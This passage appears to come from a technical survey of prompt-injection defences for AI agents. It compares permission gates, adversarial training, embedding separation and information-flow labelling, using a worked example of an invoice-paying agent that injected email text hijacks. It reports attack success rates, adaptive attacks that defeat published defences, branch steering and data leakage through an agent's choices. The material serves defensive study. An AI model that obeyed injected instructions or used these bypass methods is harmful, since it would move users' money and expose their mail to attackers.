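| Progent, all four areas | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | model calls during each task |
| Progent, banking only | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% | model calls during each task |
| NOMOS, banking only | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | microseconds per check |
| FORGE, all four areas | Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 → 7.7 seconds per run |

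The task completion figures in the first row come from an earlier version of the Progent paper, which Yu and colleagues cite. Only the two banking rows use the same model and attack. The FORGE row starts from a lower attack rate because both of its agents also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, and revised the banking version after seeing how it affected harmless tasks. There are only 16 banking tasks, so the difference between Progent and NOMOS in tasks completed could be due to chance.

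One banking task is almost the same as Dana's. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the file contains the only copy of the payee's account number. Progent's rules were based on the user's request, which did not mention an account, so they could not specify which account to pay, and in three runs the agent paid the attacker. NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This blocked the attacker's account, but it also blocked the legitimate payee's, because the user had not named or paid either one. Progent would therefore probably allow failure B. NOMOS would stop it, but would also stop the correct payment if Acme were a new supplier.

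Permissions can also depend on the plan the agent chooses. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which selects the permissions that a proposed plan needs. They object that a plan can be more intrusive than the task requires, in which case even the minimum permissions for the plan are too broad. Dana's agent could search her mailbox for "Acme October invoice", or it could send the whole mailbox to an outside service for analysis. Both plans might find the invoice, but the second cannot work without permission to disclose all her mail. Zhou and Zhang would therefore look for a plan π that satisfies

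π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve the goal g to a standard q, A(π) is the set of permissions that π needs, and G is what the user has already granted. If no such plan exists, the agent has to ask for more authority or settle for less.

An agent often can't finish planning until it has gathered information, so Zhou and Zhang propose authorising a limited search first and the remaining steps later. But a plan made after reading Acme's email may include an action an attacker requested in the email, and permissions fitted exactly to that plan would allow that action.

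### Errors of translation

Yu and colleagues measured how often a model translating a policy produces rules that cannot work. They had a 26-billion-parameter open model translate the two τ²-bench policies, one for an airline and one for a shop, five times each. Structural defects appeared in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of the 53 for the shop (13%).

The shop's policy, for example, requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. Other rules required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight, or checked an argument that the tool didn't have.

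Ordinary code can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, but it cannot check whether a rule means the same as the original sentence. In a telephone company's policy, the model turned "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by running the rules over old conversations in which the agent had succeeded without them. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

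That test detects overly strict rules, because they block legitimate work. Missing or overly loose rules are harder to notice because they block nothing. With the NOMOS gate in place, the share of changes to customers' records that broke the retail policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 came under two clauses that the model had never turned into rules, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Yu and colleagues also cite AgentSpec's results for rules that a model wrote for embodied agents. Their precision was 95.56% and their recall 70.96%, so the rules were seldom wrong when they fired but missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

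In the airline test, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent made 116 changes instead of 353, so part of the improvement came from acting less. It still completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%. In retail, task completion fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Both differences in task completion could be due to chance.

Even the 66.3% depends on how one reads the policy. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but one "yes" could cover a single change or everything the agent has just proposed. Yu and colleagues counted one change per confirmation. Under the looser reading, the rate without the gate drops to 36.8%. Translating such a clause into code requires choosing a reading, and the airline should probably make that policy decision itself.

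Translation can also lose an important word. In an example from Li and colleagues, a skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The model left out "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved one appointment.

A correct rule can still lose its conditions on the way to the service that applies it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that grants permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as

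α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects that those credentials and checks allow. The function α describes these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. In the example, sending the summary to Bob is in the left-hand side but not the right. Code can check the requirement when the policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects are written in a simple enough language, such as Datalog. Someone must also update the descriptions whenever a tool's behaviour changes.

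### Changing the rule during a task

Fixed rules work poorly when the agent discovers which tools it needs only as it works. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent needs permission only to find that email. After reading the list, it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, which takes three more tools. One of those messages contains an injected order to forward the inbox to a stranger. The legitimate request and the attack both reach the agent as text in an email.

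Progent lets a model propose new rules after a tool call. To limit the attacker's influence, the model first decides whether an update might be needed without seeing the tool's result, and reads the result only if the answer is yes. An SMT solver then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

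and otherwise needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the updates. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

The 1.0% attack rate in the table is not a test of this guarantee, because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions to simulate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which reduced the attack rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion of permissions, no attack succeeded.

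An update that narrows the rules can also do harm. Suppose Dana's agent starts with permission to pay Acme up to 2,000 euros into any account. It reads the altered email from failure B, and the model proposes restricting payments to the account number in that email. The new rule allows fewer transfers than the old one, so Progent would apply it without human approval. The rule would permit the payment to the attacker and block any payment to Acme's real account.

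Only Dana, or someone else with authority over the firm's payments, may widen the rules, so an instruction in the invoice can't do so. Zhou and Zhang extend the point to other sources. If the grant allows a message to the partner's contact, the agent can use a trusted directory to find the contact's name, Alice. If a document also tells the agent to copy in Bob, following that instruction would require a wider grant, which the document has no authority to give. Restricting a source to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve this, since a single "yes" to whether a draft may leave the company is enough to release it.

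Dana's firm may also want rules that she cannot relax. Progent supports these with a fixed policy that it checks before the task's own rules. The task's rules cannot permit a call that the fixed policy forbids. A user can also authorise some changes in advance, such as by letting the agent follow instructions from her manager's task list within a stated set of actions.

### Actions that are permitted but unwanted

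The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Applied to Dana's agent, it prevents failure A, because paying an invoice doesn't require permission to forward mail. Adding a budget also prevents failure D. However, even very narrow permissions would not solve the whole problem.

They don't prevent failure B, since paying Acme requires permission to make a transfer, and Dana expects the agent to take the account number from the invoice. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need no more than the minimum privileges for the task, such as when a seller manipulates an agent into preferring the seller's product and any of several products would satisfy the request. Each purchase is within scope, so a scope check would allow it.

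In the NOMOS tests, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent made the injected payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. The benchmark did not count these payments as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing, though the user would still have lost the money. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 runs.

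Narrowing the rules further would stop some of these payments, but it would also block some legitimate work. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one correction to the NOMOS rules made the gate refuse messages and other changes aimed at targets the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of the harmless tasks required the agent to find out from a message or web page whom to contact, and the rule could not distinguish these contacts from ones supplied by an attacker.

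Least privilege does limit the damage. If the agent has a budget of 2,000 euros and no permission to send mail, failure B can cost Dana's firm at most 2,000 euros, and her mailbox stays private. A firm might tolerate an occasional loss of that size on supplier payments, but few would accept the same odds of failure from an agent that deletes old backups, where a single permitted deletion of the wrong backup could be permanent.

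## Whether the model itself can tell instructions from injected text

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but preventing the hijacking would be better. Developers have tried to make models resist injected text by labelling text with its source, training the model to rank instructions by source, and giving data a different internal form from instructions. The best models of late 2026 resist most injections, but some researchers argue that no model of the current kind can ever resist them reliably enough to support a guarantee.

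### Role markers

Reserved tokens mark each message's role. An attacker might try to forge them by typing a marker into an email, so that the text after it looks like a message from Dana. The software can prevent this by encoding the typed marker as ordinary text when it converts the email into tokens. The model then receives correct labels, but it might not act on them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label. They used probes, which estimate from a model's internal states what role it has assigned to a piece of text. Text that imitated a trusted role produced much the same states as genuine text in that role. In one set of tests, these imitations succeeded 60% of the time against leading models that otherwise almost never failed. Before the model had generated any tokens,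 the probe readings predicted which attacks would succeed. A model could therefore treat an email that sounds like Dana partly as if it were a request from Dana, even when the email is still labelled as tool output.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers train a model to respect the labels by giving it conflicting instructions from different sources and rewarding it for following the higher-ranked source. OpenAI automates much of this with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful injections. The model under training then learns to resist these attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

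TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in the August 2026 results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower rates for Astra, at 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones. These rates are averages per attack across OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability that a real deployment gets hijacked. Both the training and these tests use GPT-Red's approach, which may make the model seem somewhat more resistant than it is.

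Training on more attacks doesn't always make a model more robust. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. The researchers ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They retrained one copy of the model on the 7,132 working attacks the first attacker found, and another on the 4,282 the second found. They tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks already known to be weak spots. In the worst case, attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. These are small numbers, but training on the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four set-ups. The researchers' explanation is that automated attackers tend to reword a trick that already works, so a model may train on thousands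 of versions of a few attacks.

The training method PIPETTE rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained agent completed 64.95% of harmless tasks, up from 61.86% before, so its resistance did not come from giving up whenever a document looked suspicious.

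Checking whether an action serves the request is a better rule than ignoring every instruction from a tool, since users ask agents to follow recipes and to-do lists. But it wouldn't help with failure B, the altered account number, because paying the account on the invoice looks exactly like what Dana asked for.

### Marking data inside the model

A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "pay" has the same embedding in Dana's request as in Acme's email. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that belongs to data. If e is the usual embedding and R the rotation, then

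instruction token: e

data token: Re

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the relations between words within the data stay the same, but each token's embedding now also encodes its source. Learning a second set of embeddings from scratch would double the size of the embedding layer and require a lot of training text with every token labelled as instruction or data.

An attacker who can only write text cannot undo the rotation, because the software decides which tokens to rotate. However, the software must know each token's role in advance, and *ASIDE* does not address general assistants that have to work out the roles as they run. This causes difficulty when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email, because the email is then both instructions and data. The later layers also process rotated and unrotated tokens together, so the model still has to learn not to obey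 the rotated ones.

The case for changing the architecture rested partly on *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), which found that larger models were no better at separating the two. For example, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the 7-billion one. The paper conjectured that scale alone would not solve the problem and that developers would need explicit countermeasures. This conjecture has held up fairly well, since OpenAI credits Astra's gains to adversarial training. But those gains did not require a new architecture.

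### Injection success rates in 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from the security firm Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition Gray Swan held with several AI companies and the UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. The models' capability correlated only weakly with their robustness.

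Each participant could see the conversation and knew which harmful tool call to aim for. Real attackers rarely have that much information, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. However, most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply concealed it. In those scenarios, an attack that made the agent send Dana's money to a stranger would not have counted if the agent then told her about it. The rate of harmful actions may therefore have been higher than the scored success rate.

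Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026. There is now also a fixed benchmark. According to TechFeed, it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and replaced an older one that Claude models had almost saturated. Anthropic used the new benchmark in the Claude Opus 5 system card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). In late 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with results for newer models, covered in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

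| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

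The tracker and the system card may use different scenarios, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be explained by different scenarios. A firm that hosts its own copy of an open model such as Nemotron should probably assume that a determined attacker's injection will succeed.

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the formula 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ would give about 3% for 15 attempts, but the observed rate was 2.0%. The difference grows with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% within 100, where the formula would give 99%. Presumably some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and a few resist almost everything. Dana can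 therefore learn little from an average about her own set-up, which could be one of the weak ones.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that a different attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with safeguards. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

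*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. The firm's result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios, and it sets no limit on the failure rate for attacks unlike those it tested.

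### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model, and the others are for prompt injection.

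| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a separate detector | Protect AI | over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| | Model Armor | over 90% |
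| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. They also gave their attackers a lot of computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores. This is normal in security research, which tests whether a defence can fail, not how much effort an attacker will make. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

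In a subset of the tests, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Automated attacks may since have become more effective than human ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Developers can now run strong adaptive tests cheaply, but attackers with a similar tool could also search for attacks cheaply.

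None of this evidence rules out a model that resists every attack. Nasr and colleagues point out that the most an evaluation can show in a defence's favour is that the attacks tried did not break it. Concluding that every possible defence inside the model must fail requires a different kind of argument.

### The inseparability argument

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, preprint, June 2026) claims that for a broad class of models, including today's standard ones, no mechanism inside the model can guarantee that it prevents every prompt injection. The paper compares these models to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory, where attackers learned to supply data that the machine would run as code.

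Their argument has three premises about the model. One is that trusted and untrusted text share a representation. The same token gets the same embedding wherever it comes from, so nobody could tell from the embedding of "pay" alone whether Dana or Acme wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

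They also assume that nothing in the model enforces the distinction later. Position and role markers hint at a token's source, but the model can ignore both. The assumption seems right for current models, and probes by Ye and colleagues suggest that models often do ignore the markers.

The remaining premise is that the model computes its control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, from the same internal states. A model combines information from different parts of its input through an operation called attention. In simplified form, the state from which it chooses its next token contains the sum

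h = Σ_{j∈T} αⱼvⱼ + Σ_{j∈U} αⱼvⱼ

where T is the set of trusted positions, U is the set of untrusted ones, vⱼ is what position j contributes and αⱼ is the weight it receives. Unless every weight in the second sum is zero, Acme's email affects h. An agent that gave the email no weight could not read the amount on the invoice, so this premise is hard to avoid for any useful agent. It establishes only that the email enters the calculation, though, and a decision need not change with everything that enters its calculation.

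### The error formula and the assumption behind it

Suppose someone has to guess from an internal state whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, and that the two are equally common. Pant and colleagues use a standard result for the lowest possible error rate:

P\* = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of states, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The formula follows in two steps. If the guesser answers "trusted" for every state in a set S, and P and Q are the trusted and untrusted distributions, the error rate is

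½ (1 − P(S)) + ½ Q(S) = ½ (1 − [P(S) − Q(S)])

The best choice of S maximises the difference in square brackets, and that maximum is TV. With a TV distance of 0.98, the error is ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, so even an ideal guesser misjudges one item in a hundred.

That would be a serious error rate for an agent that reads hundreds of emails, and an attacker would try to write emails that fall in the overlap. Pant and colleagues give a version of the formula for an attacker who chooses the text to make the distance as small as possible, but they don't estimate how small it could get.

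Pant and colleagues prove the overlap for raw embeddings from the shared vocabulary. But a model makes its decisions from later internal states, which also reflect the surrounding text and its markers. For these states, they assume the overlap, though it isn't inevitable. If the software prevents forged markers, the tokens up to any point in the sequence determine which role that point belongs to. A model that gave every different sequence a slightly different internal state would therefore keep trusted and untrusted states apart. The distance would be 1, and an ideal guesser's error would be zero. Pant and colleagues reply that perfect separation would leave the model unable to process user input in the same space as instructions, but two kinds of text can have distinct states and still both influence the output.

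They also tried to support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another measure of how far apart two distributions are. MMD rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer measured. They interpret this as substantial remaining overlap. However, MMD can be small even when two distributions share no points, if their points lie close together, so these values cannot show that the states overlap. The two samples were also system prompts and users' messages, which differ in subject and style as well as source.

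The findings of Ye and colleagues are better evidence because they concern text that imitates a role it doesn't have. They suggest that the states are similar enough for existing models to confuse them. But the findings come from certain models, and different training might change the result.

### From "not certified" to "fails"

Pant and colleagues need one more step to get from confusion about sources to impossibility. They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires a model to make the same control decisions on any two untrusted texts that mean the same. In symbols, for trusted instructions s and untrusted texts u and u′,

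u ≡ u′ ⇒ C(s‖u) = C(s‖u′)

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as", ‖ joins two texts together and C gives the probability of each control decision. People can reword or encode a message in endless ways, and training covers only a finite number of them. So good behaviour on the versions in the training data does not certify good behaviour on the rest.

The proof is sound up to this point, but it then concludes that the property fails for some version outside the training data, which doesn't follow. A calculator tested on a thousand sums may add every pair of numbers correctly, even though the tests don't guarantee its next answer. A model that refused every request would also have the property, however few examples its training had covered. Pant and colleagues have shown only that finite training and testing cannot by themselves certify a model. Someone might still certify one by other means,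 such as a proof about its weights, though that looks very far off for a large model.

Their experiment doesn't fill the gap. They tried five injections on each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The replies changed in length and tone, but Pant and colleagues concede that this doesn't violate the strict definition, which covers only control decisions. They also cite earlier work in which a model complied with a harmful request it had refused once a meaningless string was added. That work shows that real models have lacked the property, but not that every model must lack it.

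### A property that permits injection

The definition causes more problems for the conclusion. Under Semantic-Faithful Control, a model's decisions may depend on what a text means but not on how it is encoded. Suppose Acme's email contains a plain order to forward Dana's mailbox, as in failure A, and the model always obeys such orders, however they are worded or encoded. The model satisfies the property because it treats all versions alike, yet the attacker gets Dana's mail every time.

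A model can also lack the property without causing harm. A model that reads ordinary invoices but declines to act on any text in an unusual encoding treats two messages with the same meaning differently, which if anything makes Dana safer. The property is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing injection. Even if the proof had no gap, it would not show that perfect prevention is impossible.

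Noninterference would come closer to what people mean by preventing injection, but it is too strict for Dana. She wants the invoice to supply only the amount and the account number, and nobody can specify that property without knowing her task.

### What the surrounding software knows

Pant and colleagues limit their claim to mechanisms inside the model. They exempt designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, designs that block attention from untrusted text to control decisions, and external policy engines that authorise tool calls. The gate on Dana's bank transfers is an external policy engine, since it doesn't use the model's internal states.

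The paper also counts *ASIDE* as an escape, which seems too generous. It argues elsewhere that even perfect knowledge of each token's position would not keep untrusted text out of control decisions, because attention mixes information from all the tokens. The same is true of *ASIDE*'s rotated embeddings, which give the model a label that an attacker cannot forge but do not stop the model from following the untrusted text.

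The error formula matters much less outside the model, because the surrounding software doesn't have to infer where text came from. It called the mail tool, so it can record that the result is Acme's email before the model reads it. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one record of where content came from and where it can flow, keeping another of who delegated authority to whom, and checking both before each tool call. Software can then enforce a separation that the model does not. However, once the model has mixed the email with Dana's request, it becomes harder to tell which parts of its output the email influenced.

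Even perfect records would not settle failure B, because they would show that the account number came from an email, as Acme's real number would on any other day.

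## Tracking the influence of untrusted content outside the model

Software can't easily determine which parts of a model's output an email influenced, so the cautious approach is to treat all of it as influenced. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, works this way. Software labels each piece of data by source and sensitivity, carries the labels along as data is combined, and checks them before allowing an action.

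### Labels and the join rule

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents. Each label has an integrity part, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can be the set of people who may read the data. Acme's email to Dana would get the label (U, {Dana, Acme}), because Dana's firm doesn't control what Acme writes and the email is only between Dana and Acme. The system message and Dana's own request normally get (T, everyone).

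When data from two sources is combined, the join rule gives the label of the result:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The integrity i₁ ⊔ i₂ is U if either input is U, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result. A join can make data less trusted or more secret, but never the reverse. The model's reply gets the join of the labels of everything in its prompt.

Before each tool call, ordinary code can check two conditions:

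- If the call has serious consequences, as a transfer does, the call and all its arguments must have integrity T.
- If the call sends data somewhere, every recipient must be among the data's permitted readers.

The condition on readers limits what an injection can make the agent disclose, but doesn't stop it from steering the agent in other ways. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) requires consequential actions to meet the integrity condition, but allows a call that sends data out if it meets either the integrity condition or the condition on readers. Dana could tell her agent to send a confidential contract to a new lawyer, as long as nothing untrusted had entered the context. After reading outside email, the agent could send data only to people already allowed to read it.

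### Failure A, label by label

In failure A, Acme's email contains an order to forward Dana's mailbox to an outside address, and the model obeys.

| What the agent does | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the system message and Dana's request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| Opens Acme's email | (U, {Dana, Acme}) | (U, {Dana, Acme}) |
| Reads the rest of the mailbox | (U, {Dana, the sender}) for each email | (U, {Dana}) |
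| Tries to send it all to the outside address | none | the check refuses the call |

Dana is the only person allowed to read every email, so the intersection contains only her. The call fails both conditions because the context is untrusted and the recipient isn't Dana. This result doesn't depend on the attacker's wording or on the model noticing the attack.

The same labels also block a legitimate payment, because even a genuine email from Acme makes the context untrusted. When Costa and colleagues added these checks to a basic GPT-4o agent, the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

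Finer labels would help if someone could work out which text influenced the model's reply. Costa and colleagues cite a method that looks for a subset of the messages that is enough to produce a similar reply, then regenerates the reply from that subset alone. The new reply needs only the subset's labels, although the omitted messages may have affected which subset the method chose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source, and lists as a challenge how finely to label a model's context.

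### One model plans and another reads

In 2023, Willison proposed a different way to keep the context trusted, which he called the Dual LLM pattern. One model has the tools and receives only trusted text, while a second model with no tools processes the untrusted data.

Debenedetti and colleagues built a working version, CaMeL, in 2025. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, the planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. For Dana, a simplified program might be:

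```
email   = search_mail("Acme invoice October")
invoice = read(email, fields=["amount", "account"])
if invoice.amount <= 2000:
    transfer("Acme", invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program, and `read` passes the email to the second model, which fills in the two fields. The planning model never receives the email or the completed fields. In failure A, the instruction to forward the mailbox reaches only the second model, which can't call tools, and the program has no step that forwards mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that trusted information alone determines the possible sequences of tool calls.

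The email can still influence which branch of the program runs. If an attacker changed the amount to 2,300 euros, the program would skip the transfer and Acme would be paid late. This "branch steering" could do more harm in a program that deletes or keeps a backup depending on the content of a message.

CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against each tool's policy. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) notes that such policies can express more than label comparisons can, but that the guarantee then depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly.

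Planning everything in advance makes some tasks impossible. If a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the list. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation by letting the reading model call tools too. Once that model has read a page from an outside site, its label includes the site as a source, and the label checks restrict which tools it can call.

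### Hidden variables and restricted answers

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual step-by-step loop. When part of a tool's result would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`. Trusted parts stay visible. The planning model can pass the name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the content just before the call.

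A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument. A policy might require a message's recipient to be trusted but accept untrusted text, so an agent could send a summary of Dana's emails to her manager. A second model without tools writes the summary, and the planning model never reads it. An attacker could still use one of the emails to falsify the summary, but couldn't change who receives it.

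Sometimes the planning model can't continue without knowing what the data contains. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES has the second model answer yes or no, and reveals only that answer to the planning model. If it is yes, the second model extracts the date and participants into another hidden variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The label also records the type of the answer, and the types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

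yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits. One bit can hardly hold an injected instruction, so a policy may let a yes or no from an untrusted email justify a consequential action. But a false "yes" can still do a lot of damage; for example, it could release a payment.

Dana's agent needs a whole account number. FIDES could restrict the answer to the format of an account number. This would block an instruction to forward her mail, but not the attacker's account number, because that has the right format too.

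### The property that FIDES enforces

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take the sequence of tool calls in a run, and let g be the function that turns the stored data before those calls into the stored data after them. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two starting states d₁ and d₂,

d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means that two states agree on all public data. With the sequence of calls held fixed, changing a secret must not change anything public.

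Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference because a secret may still influence which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent emails Acme "paying today" if the firm's balance is above 10,000 euros and "paying next week" if it isn't. Each message is fixed text, so both runs satisfy explicit secrecy, but Acme learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after a tool that might have read a secret. Their monitor can also keep a history of the run to enforce safety properties such as a budget. They consider the combination sufficient against most practical injections.

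*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in an agent, and that an agent's choices can leak data efficiently. For example, 67 two-way choices are enough to send a 20-digit number. The guarantee also assumes a deterministic model, but hosted models usually aren't deterministic.

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, also labels the choices. If a step runs only when some condition holds, the condition's label is combined with the step's. In Dana's program, the transfer depends on whether the amount in the email is at most 2,000 euros, so SPA would treat the transfer as untrusted even if every argument had come from Dana.

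### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent and with one that hides all untrusted data and has no second model to read it. The completion figures below are averages over the benchmark's four areas, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
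|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Hides all untrusted data | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

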